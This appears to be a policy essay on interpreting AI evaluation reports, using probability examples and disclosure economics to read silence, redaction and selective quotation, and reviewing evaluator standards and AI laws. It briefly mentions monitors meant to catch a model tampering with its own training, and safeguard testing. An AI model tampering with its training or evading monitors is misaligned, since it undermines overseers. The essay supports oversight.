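Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 evaluations find a serious problem (*p* = 0.2) and 800 don't. If evaluators that find no serious problem publish a favourable report 90% of the time and otherwise publish nothing, those 800 evaluations produce 720 favourable reports and 80 silences. How a reader should interpret a silence depends on what happens after the 200 evaluations that found a problem.

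Suppose a candid evaluator carries out 1,000 evaluations and finds a problem in 200 of them. It publicly dissents in 180 of those 200 and stays silent in the other 20. It also stays silent in 80 of the 800 evaluations where it finds no problem. Of its 100 silences, 20 conceal a problem, so the chance that a silent evaluator has found a problem is still 0.2, the same as before the reader noticed the silence. This evaluator is as likely to be silent when it has found a problem as when it hasn't, so the reader learns nothing from its silence.

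A cautious evaluator dissents in only 60 of the 200 cases where there is a problem and stays silent in the other 140. The evaluator is silent in 220 cases overall, so the chance that there is a problem when the evaluator is silent rises to 140 out of 220, or 0.64.

When there is a problem, an accommodating evaluator also dissents in 60 cases, but it publishes a favourable report in another 60 and stays silent in 80. If it is silent, the chance of a problem is 0.5, which is lower than for the cautious evaluator only because it reports favourably on some systems that have problems. Of its 780 favourable reports, 60 conceal a problem, so the chance that a favourable report conceals one is 0.08.

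If a contract bans all publication, the evaluator is silent all 1,000 times and the chance stays at 0.2.

| Evaluator | What it does after finding a serious problem | Chance of a problem after silence | Chance after a favourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | Dissents 90%, silent 10% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Cautious | Dissents 30%, silent 70% | 0.64 | 0 |
| Accommodating | Dissents 30%, favourable report 30%, silent 40% | 0.5 | 0.08 |
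| Banned from publishing | Silent 100% | 0.2 | No reports |

The zeros apply only to problems the evaluator found. A model can still have a problem that the evaluator missed.

A reader usually doesn't know whether an evaluator is candid or cautious, and its record is of limited help. With these numbers, a candid evaluator has about a 14% chance of completing ten evaluations without publishing a disagreement, and a cautious one has about a 54% chance, so a reader who sees no disagreements in ten evaluations should suspect caution. But if only 2% of evaluations find a serious problem, the chances are 83% and 94%, and the record hardly distinguishes the two. Serious problems may well have been that rare from 2023 to 2025, when evaluators mostly thought the models were too weak to be very dangerous.

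### Why withheld news can be bad news

Economists have a well-known argument that silence should be very revealing. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller with a closed box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet about it, but can't lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller does best to state the true number.

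Economists call this unravelling, because the sellers with the best news speak first and leave the rest looking worse. Smith works through the steps in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, using students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, everyone else looks like a 2.9 student, so those above 2.9 want to reveal theirs too. The remaining students then look like 2.45 students, and so on to the bottom.

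Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product. The buyer assumes that any fact the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom pointed out that this depends on the strong assumption that the buyer can detect withholding, which amounts to being able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know."

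A developer with an approval right is much like the apple seller. If everyone knew that an evaluator had finished its report, and the developer had no reason to withhold a good one, readers could treat an unreleased report as a bad one. A developer with only a redaction right can't suppress the verdict, so a missing verdict would more likely be the evaluator's own decision.

### Why the argument often fails

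Readers often don't know whether there is any news to withhold. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet even about things rivals couldn't use. In the model Smith presents from this work, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so managers with bad news stay silent and readers can't tell the two groups apart.

This greatly changes the result for the apples. Suppose half the sellers have never counted their apples. Those who have counted will stay silent if they have fewer than about 41, and buyers will value an unlabelled box as if it held 41. If only a tenth of the sellers haven't counted, the figure drops to 24, so even a few such sellers make it much easier for the others to hide a low count.

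Disclosure can also cost money. In a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, which Smith also explains, a company pays a fixed cost to disclose, perhaps because rivals learn from what it reveals. If labelling a box costs as much as ten apples, sellers with fewer than 20 apples won't label theirs, and buyers will value an unlabelled box at ten apples. Buyers still discount unlabelled boxes, but they no longer assume the boxes are empty.

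Smith suggests that disclosure costs better explain a company's silence when it plainly has the information, as when it redacts contracts it must file with the SEC. Dye's model fits better when outsiders can't tell whether the company has the information, as when a drug company may or may not have trial results yet. AI evaluations include both situations.

Companies also disclose more bad news than these models predict. Smith suggests, among other reasons, that they want a reputation for being forthcoming and fear lawsuits over late disclosure. Anthropic published Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, which would be hard to explain if developers cared only about how their next model looked.

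### Whether people notice what is missing

All of these models assume that readers think carefully about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this with 422 people in a laboratory. A sender saw a secret number and either revealed it truthfully or stayed silent, and a receiver then guessed it. The sender earned more when the guess was high, and the receiver earned more when it was accurate, so receivers should have guessed the lowest possible number whenever the sender stayed silent.

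Receivers guessed too high when senders withheld a number. Senders noticed, and many withheld low numbers. Over 45 rounds, play slowly moved towards full disclosure only when receivers learned the true number after every round. Giving them overall statistics on how often senders disclosed each number didn't have this effect. Some people who withheld shrewdly as senders were still naive as receivers. In the final version of the paper, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) reported that senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average.

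Film studios seem to benefit from the same mistake. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films, some of which the studios had withheld from critics before opening. Withholding was associated with 10 to 30% more domestic box-office revenue and with disappointed fans. Studios don't choose these films at random, so other factors may explain some of the extra revenue. Moviegoers find out whether a film is bad when they watch it, but someone reading about an AI model may never learn what an unpublished evaluation found. The laboratory subjects failed to improve when they had similarly little feedback.

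### Unannounced evaluations

If nobody announced an evaluation, silence is very weak evidence of a problem. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the cautious evaluator tested the model, and a 20% chance that the model has a serious problem that testing would reveal. Silence raises the chance of a serious problem only to 24%, compared with 64% when everyone knows that the evaluation took place.

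A developer that doesn't announce its evaluations until it likes the results can drop an unfavourable one with little harm to its reputation. The evaluator can't easily make this public, since even confirming that it had access may break its confidentiality agreement.

Later events sometimes reveal that someone was withholding information. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Kwon, 1988) considers investors who learn bad news about a company from another source. If the managers then disclose that things aren't as bad as investors feared, they evidently had the information already. Similarly, suppose outsiders discover that a model helps with cyberattacks, and the next day its developer produces a months-old evaluation that found only modest help. Readers could reasonably wonder what other evaluations the developer has withheld.

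### Silent exits

A silent exit has the same effect, except that the developer may have read the evaluator's verdict before leaving. Suppose each company in a joint assessment has a 20% chance of receiving an alarming private report. Half of those that receive one withdraw, and no other company does. A company that stays then has an 11% chance of having received one, so its continued participation is mildly reassuring.

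Every company that left had an alarming report, but readers can't distinguish those companies from the ones that declined at the start or that the evaluator never approached. So they shouldn't assume that any particular absent company had an alarming report.

### Redaction statements

An outside reader can at least learn from a redaction statement whether important information was withheld. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR distinguished between a plain statement that nothing important is missing and a "qualified" statement that something important is.

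A plain statement covers only what the evaluator judged important to its own conclusions, so it may leave out information that a reader with a different question needs.

If a qualified statement doesn't indicate which way the missing evidence points, a reader should become less certain but not assume that evidence is damning. Developers have commercial reasons to remove both good and bad news. Smith notes that companies are especially likely to hide good news when competitors could profit from it. Anthropic's redactions from METR's autumn assessment may be an example. But rapid progress was also the safety concern in that assessment, so a company would remove much the same passages whether it was protecting its secrets or playing down the danger.

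A report with no redaction statement is harder to interpret. An evaluator that is free to include one can do so in a sentence, and METR has gone further in a review of Anthropic's risk report by trying to mark each place where non-public evidence informed its conclusions. If evaluators routinely include redaction statements, readers will have good reason to be suspicious when one is missing. But if the contract forbids any mention of redactions, readers can't infer anything about the findings from the missing statement.

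### Selective quotation

Endorsements differ from silence because they give readers some real evidence, although the developer may have chosen it. Milgrom also considered a salesman whose buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst of them.

Suppose an evaluator runs ten unrelated tests, and the score on each is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The two best scores will average about 91 and 82, though all ten average 50. If the developer quotes only those two, the scores it reports are accurate, but a reader who doesn't know there were ten tests might take them as typical. A reader who does know should expect the other eight to average about 41.

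Quoted conclusions can mislead in the same way if the developer leaves out an important reservation, as OpenAI did with METR's complaint about how little time it had to test o3. Readers can find what was left out in a few minutes if the evaluator has published its own report. Otherwise, they have to trust the developer to quote fairly.

### Narrow tests and bare names

Readers can easily mistake a favourable result on one danger for approval of the whole model. Suppose a model has an independent 10% chance of a serious problem in each of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and sabotage. The chance of at least one problem is about 34%. If a perfect test rules out a cyberattack problem, that chance falls only to about 27%.

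A reviewer's brief can also be too narrow to cover the decision that readers care about. METR never endorsed releasing gpt-oss, for example, so citing its review of the model as support for the release would have misrepresented the review.

A system card may only list an evaluator among the organisations that tested the model. This shows that the evaluator had some access, but leaves out what it found, which the reader most needs to know. Suppose a developer quotes a good finding 70% of the time and otherwise only names the evaluator. When the finding is bad, the developer never quotes it, but names the evaluator 80% of the time. A reader who starts with the same 0.2 chance of a serious problem should raise it to 0.4 on seeing only the name, and would be wrong to feel reassured.

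A developer may have innocent reasons for naming an evaluator in a model card without reporting what it found. A government evaluator's findings on biological weapons may be too dangerous to publish, and some tests finish after the developer has written the card. Even so, a developer could usually report in one sentence whether the evaluator had any serious concerns.

### Dull reasons for silence

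People who have worked on evaluations could fairly object that this account makes silence sound more sinister than it usually is. The one researcher who understood the test may have left. The evaluator may have received the model too late to finish, or found its results too noisy to publish. A small nonprofit may prefer to spend its time on the next model, since few people read reports on the last one.

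Silence is much weaker evidence of a problem when evaluators often have mundane reasons for not publishing. Suppose such reasons prevent publication in half of all evaluations, regardless of what the evaluator found. The cautious evaluator is then silent 85% of the time when it has found a problem and 55% of the time when it hasn't. Its silence raises the chance of a problem from 0.2 to only 0.28, compared with 0.64 without the mundane reasons, so a reader who treats every missing report as a cover-up would usually be wrong.

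The developer controls some of the mundane reasons for an evaluator's silence. It decides when testing starts and how much the evaluator can see, so a company that expects an unwelcome result could allow too little time to establish it. The evaluator would then truthfully say that its results were inconclusive. An outside reader would find it hard to tell this company from one that was simply rushing to release.

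Evaluators can help outside readers by explaining their silence when they are free to. An evaluator with a right to describe the limits of its work can usually publish an explanation such as "We ran out of time," which reveals no trade secrets. If it has this right and still won't explain a missing report, it deserves more suspicion than an evaluator whose contract forbids it from explaining.

Lateness may be a weak signal too. Newswise describes research on more than 30,000 film reviews and nearly 33,000 video game reviews from 2011 to 2014. Media outlets tended to delay unfavourable reviews of heavily marketed products by one to three days, which could push a film review past the opening-day publicity. AI evaluators have many more reasons to be late than film critics, so a missing report on release day means little by itself. Staff shortages and unfinished tests become less convincing explanations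 after six months.

### Questions to ask of any report

A reader usually can't find out how likely an evaluator was to dissent, but may find answers to some more practical questions in the report and the developer's announcement. Several of these questions draw on guidance for evaluators from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada.

- If the evaluator had reached the opposite conclusion, could it have published that? A favourable report is much stronger evidence if the developer had no power to block an unfavourable one.
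- Has the evaluator published its own account, or is there only the developer's summary? If both exist, the differences between them are worth reading first.
- What was the evaluation meant to find out? A test of how a model treats an ordinary user who asks once is poor evidence about an attacker who rewords the same request hundreds of times.
- Which model did the evaluator test, with what settings, and was it the version the developer released?
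- If the evaluator reviewed a document, which version did it read? METR promised a further review of Anthropic's February risk report if the final public wording changed in ways that materially affected its opinions.
- How uncertain is the result? A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of about 74 to 89. If a developer treats 85 as the danger level, a score of 83 doesn't show that the model is below it.
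- What is missing, did it affect the conclusions, and has anyone else seen it? Evaluators can share sensitive findings with governments or other trusted bodies without publishing them. A gap in the public report is less worrying if someone independent has read the full version.
- What does the evaluator receive from the developer, including free use of its models?
- Has this evaluator ever published a disagreement with a developer it depends on?

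## Terms and institutions that would make public dissent easier

Drug companies blocked inconvenient research long before AI evaluation existed, and medicine has already tried some of the remedies now proposed for AI.

### The thyroid study that Boots blocked

In the late 1980s, a subsidiary of the British company Boots paid Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug Synthroid with three competing versions. Her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. By the end of 1990, she had found that the four drugs were interchangeable, which was against the company's interests because Synthroid led the market.

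Boots spent the next few years attacking the study. The university investigated its complaints and found only minor faults, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* accepted Dong's paper for January 1995. Boots then invoked the contract. The university told Dong and her colleagues that they would have to defend any lawsuit without its help, so they withdrew the paper less than two weeks before publication. Later that year, Boots researchers published their own analysis of her data and reached the opposite conclusion.

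*The Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1996. Synthroid's new owner eventually dropped its objection, and the paper appeared in April 1997, more than six years after Dong finished the work. She and her colleagues estimated that Americans could save $356 million a year by switching to the other versions.

Dong's contract gave Boots much the same power that the approval clause in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts gives OpenAI. She also had the backing of a large university and a leading journal ready to publish her work, which is more than most AI evaluators have.

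In September 2001, the editors of leading medical journals jointly announced that they would refuse studies in which the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Drug companies could keep the right to approve publication, but then they could not publish favorable results in the journals doctors read.

The evidence on how much this changed is mixed. Kevin Schulman and colleagues surveyed American medical schools soon afterwards and concluded in 2002 that the schools routinely took part in industry research that fell short of the editors' standards. In 2005, Michelle Mello and colleagues found that more than 85% of the schools' contract offices would refuse a clause letting the sponsor decide whether to publish. But half would let the sponsor draft the paper, and the offices were answering questions about hypothetical clauses, not signed contracts.

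Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues read the protocols for 44 industry trials in Denmark from the mid-1990s. In half of them, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the text, or both, and none of the published papers mentioned these restrictions. Protocols from 2004, three years after the editors' announcement, contained similar restrictions. The rules probably made American universities firmer about the worst clauses without stopping companies from asking for them elsewhere.

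No one in AI controls publication the way journal editors do. Evaluators publish on their own websites, and a developer can announce a favourable result without anyone's permission.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has tried to set common terms. Its AEF-1 standard of December 2025 lists minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent, and comes with a checklist readers can use to compare evaluators' terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz and Charles Foster among AEF-1's authors. Stosz works at Transluce and Foster at METR, so the evaluators largely wrote the standard for themselves.

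METR, Transluce and SecureBio have all used AEF-1. SecureBio reports that it asks developers for versions of their models without safety filters, and it has published its own accounts of pre-release tests, including one on GPT-5.5.

AEF-1 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these conditions leave large gaps. The checklist covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", but not people who have just left the company or hope to join it. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about the previous four years.

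Some of Bak-Coleman's examples are real cases. One member of METR's team for the autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. He learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which the checklist question didn't require. He also notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 and that Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the arrangement. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

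The Forum could easily close these gaps by adding one question about the last four years and another about job offers. It could also bar anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, as Apollo Research does.

Bak-Coleman's harder objection is that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI is a good test because it looks fairly independent on paper. Transluce takes no payment and will report its working conditions under AEF-1, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. But the two organisations also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, and haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while it negotiates the terms of its second, and disclosing its working conditions wouldn't remove the pressure this creates.

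In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more demanding terms for evaluators who work inside companies. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter would limit redactions to a "time-limited" process protecting intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. It would also let evaluators speak to company boards without going through management, and report where they disagree with each other or with the company's employees. That last condition would directly help dissent, because evaluators could include disagreements in their normal reports.

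The letter also asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. It mentions protection from lawsuits and funding that continues after a critical report, but not a right to keep testing the company's models, though evaluators seem most afraid of losing that access.

Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms on redactions and access that fall short of the letter's minimum conditions, though it disclosed them. Developers now know that evaluators will waive a minimum condition for a first pilot, which makes it a bargaining position.

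### Testing claims or publishing evidence

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. For example, if a developer claimed that its monitors would catch a model tampering with its own training, the evaluator would look for cases the monitors missed. A dissenting report is a normal outcome of this exercise, so the evaluator wouldn't need to explain why it criticized its host. Apollo warns that the exercise may achieve little if the findings don't influence the developer's decisions.

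The developer could still avoid dissent by choosing which claims to make. If it makes no claim about whether its staff read the monitors' alerts, an evaluator limited to checking the developer's claims has nothing to disprove on that point.

Cotra, who thinks companies' current claims are too vague to test, wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses and publish as much of the evidence as they can. She expects three benefits:

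- Companies could learn from one another's safety work. They find it difficult to share details privately for social and legal reasons, so they mostly learn from what rivals publish.
- Scientists outside the industry could join the argument. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but would gain much less than company employees from moving fast.
- Readers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one.

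The third benefit matters most for dissent, because it makes it harder for a developer to profit from choosing a lenient evaluator.

Anthropic fears the first benefit, at least where the evidence concerns how fast a company is improving its models. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time will prevent full openness. The report she co-wrote on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but omitted the investigators' prompts. Evidence about whether a safeguard works should usually be easier to publish than evidence about what is speeding up research, so her approach probably suits questions about safeguards much better.

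### Announcing evaluations when they start

A developer can't leave an evaluation silently if the public already knows about it. Transluce announced its pilot in mid-November, about three weeks before the work was due to start, so readers will notice if no report appears. A rule could extend this to every evaluation by requiring a public entry that lists the evaluator, the developer, the question, the start date and the report's due date.

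Medical journals have tested this idea too. From July 2005, the same editors refused to publish new trials unless they were publicly registered before enrolling patients. Between May and October that year, the number of trials on the main American register rose from 13,153 to 22,714. Companies and universities could already register their trials before the rule, and most of the new entries evidently came from people who hadn't done so until the editors required it.

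Registration worked less well once researchers learned to do the minimum. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues checked 323 published trials in 2009 and found that fewer than half had been registered before they ended with a clear main outcome. Of those, about a third had discrepancies between their registered and published outcomes. An AI register with vague entries would have the same weakness, since a developer could narrow the question halfway through and the final report would still appear on time.

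Developers will object that an announcement reveals an unreleased model. The entry could leave out the model's name, or the evaluator could announce a standing arrangement covering whatever the company builds in the next six months. Either option would still give rivals a hint, but a smaller one than they get from job advertisements and data-centre construction.

### Who should read the full report, and who should referee the cuts

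Sending someone the unredacted report lets at least one reader act on the hidden evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the developer make a senior employee formally responsible for answering the findings. It also recommends that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and then to a government if that fails.

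They also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and developers to publish replies saying which recommendations they will adopt. Frequent reports would make each disagreement less dramatic. The replies would also help, because they would make it public when a company ignored a criticism.

A government may lack the expertise to understand a report or the power to act on it. The officials who oversee the weapons laboratories have that power.

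The developer now decides whether its own redactions are justified. An independent referee could instead read the full report, hear both sides and rule on each redaction. Similarly, American judges in freedom-of-information cases can read withheld documents in private before deciding whether an agency must release them.

The referee would have to understand AI research well enough to know what a rival could use, and nearly everyone who does has worked for a developer or hopes to. Appeals would also take time. If the evaluator could publish the disputed passage after a short deadline, the developer couldn't gain by delaying, but something dangerous might be published because the referee was slow. A better default might be to publish the rest of the report on time and mark the disputed passage as under review.

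### Guaranteed access and pooled payment

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) proposes that joint testing programmes set multi-year access terms in writing and share them with participants. It applies this standard to Kenya's part in a joint exercise on AI agents and finds that the public record doesn't show how long access lasted or whether it could be renewed.

Longer contracts would make dissent less risky for evaluators. In the earlier illustration, an evaluator with a 25% chance of permanently losing access faced an expected loss equivalent to one year's access if it published a disagreement. If its contract guaranteed access for the next three years whatever it published, it would risk only the years after that, and the expected loss would fall to about half a year's access. This protection would shrink as the contract neared its end, and in the final year the expected loss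 would return to a full year's access.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members to supply the first money. This would help evaluators that depend on a single client's fees, but it would do less for METR, which depends on access rather than fees. The Forum's member companies would also have to give up control of the fund's spending.

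A fund would do more if it also chose the evaluator. In the Gujarat experiment, false reports fell sharply when plants could no longer choose their auditors, but the new system also included pooled pay and surprise re-tests. Random assignment is straightforward with dozens of firms that measure chimney smoke, but few organisations can evaluate AI, and they have different specialities. A random choice could send an expert on biological weapons to study a model's deceptiveness. The fund might do better to rotate among the two or three teams qualified for each kind of risk.

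### What the law requires now

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest in requiring outside tests. It is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The Code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe, and for developers that search early for a qualified evaluator but can't find one.

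According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories' reports to regulators should document external evaluations in detail, though the public may get only a high-level summary. The Code also bars signatories from retaliating against evaluators who test a model after its release and publish their findings, as long as the evaluators follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. This protection is close to what the Forum asks for in its letter, but it doesn't extend to unreleased models.

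The European Commission may eventually offer evaluators access to models that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Draft rules that the Future of Life Institute (2026) reviewed in April would let the Commission demand a model's weights, inspect the systems running the model, and get every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission would then decide what the experts could publish.

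California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in a published framework how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. It doesn't require any outside evaluation, so a developer could comply by truthfully reporting that it used none. The law's redaction rules are more useful, because a developer that cuts material from these documents must describe and justify the cuts where it can, and keep the full text for five years. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an evaluator's published disagreement could give the state attorney general a reason to ask for the unredacted text.

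New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, and like that law, it lets developers decide whether to hire an outside evaluator.

Illinois has gone further. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the governor has signed SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. An auditor could presumably report that a company had broken its own safety policy. It is less clear whether an auditor could object to a policy that the company had fully followed but that was too weak.

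| Rule | Does it require outside scrutiny? | What must the developer disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories, with exceptions | Details of external evaluations to regulators; sometimes a summary to the public |
| California SB 53 | No | Its use of third parties, and their part in assessing each new model |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Much the same as in California |
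| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, an annual compliance audit | Its approach to using third parties |

None of these rules gives an evaluator a general right to publish a disagreement about an unreleased model.

### Objections to more openness

Developers might respond to stricter terms by admitting fewer evaluators. METR offered a silent exit for this reason. But Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports when it gave METR much deeper access, so a company that wants credibility may accept both stricter terms and deeper access. Drug companies also kept sponsoring trials after 2001, but they had little choice, because regulators won't approve a new drug without them. In most places, an AI developer can release a model that no outsider has tested, so evaluators who insist on good terms are in a weaker position unless the law requires outside testing.

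Some findings are also too dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* generally recommends publishing high-level findings on biological risks, but makes an exception for a finding that confirms a specific new threat. Even a one-line verdict on such a threat could help an attacker. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in what UK AISI calls a case for maximum transparency, would similarly have evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold details about weapons, cyberattacks and jailbreaks. Under either set of guidelines, an evaluator could still report that a developer's safeguards are weaker than the developer claims, provided the report doesn't explain how to defeat them.

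Commercial secrets are harder to separate from the findings, as Anthropic's autumn redactions showed. In these cases, letting an official or referee read everything would probably work better than publishing more, even though the public still couldn't check the evidence.

The most worrying objection is that companies might stop looking for problems. A developer that expects every bad result to appear in a public report, and perhaps later in a lawsuit, has a reason to run fewer tests and write less down. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may fear the legal and reputational consequences of what embedded evaluators find, and suggest agreeing in advance how to handle publication, redaction and demands from courts.

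That would reassure a company about surprises, but not about damaging findings. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem by rewarding disclosure. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it, and NASA publishes the reports without their names. A regulator could likewise go easier on a developer that found, reported and fixed a fault than on one whose fault an outsider discovered. Keeping the developer anonymous would be harder, because there are only a few developers and their models are well known.
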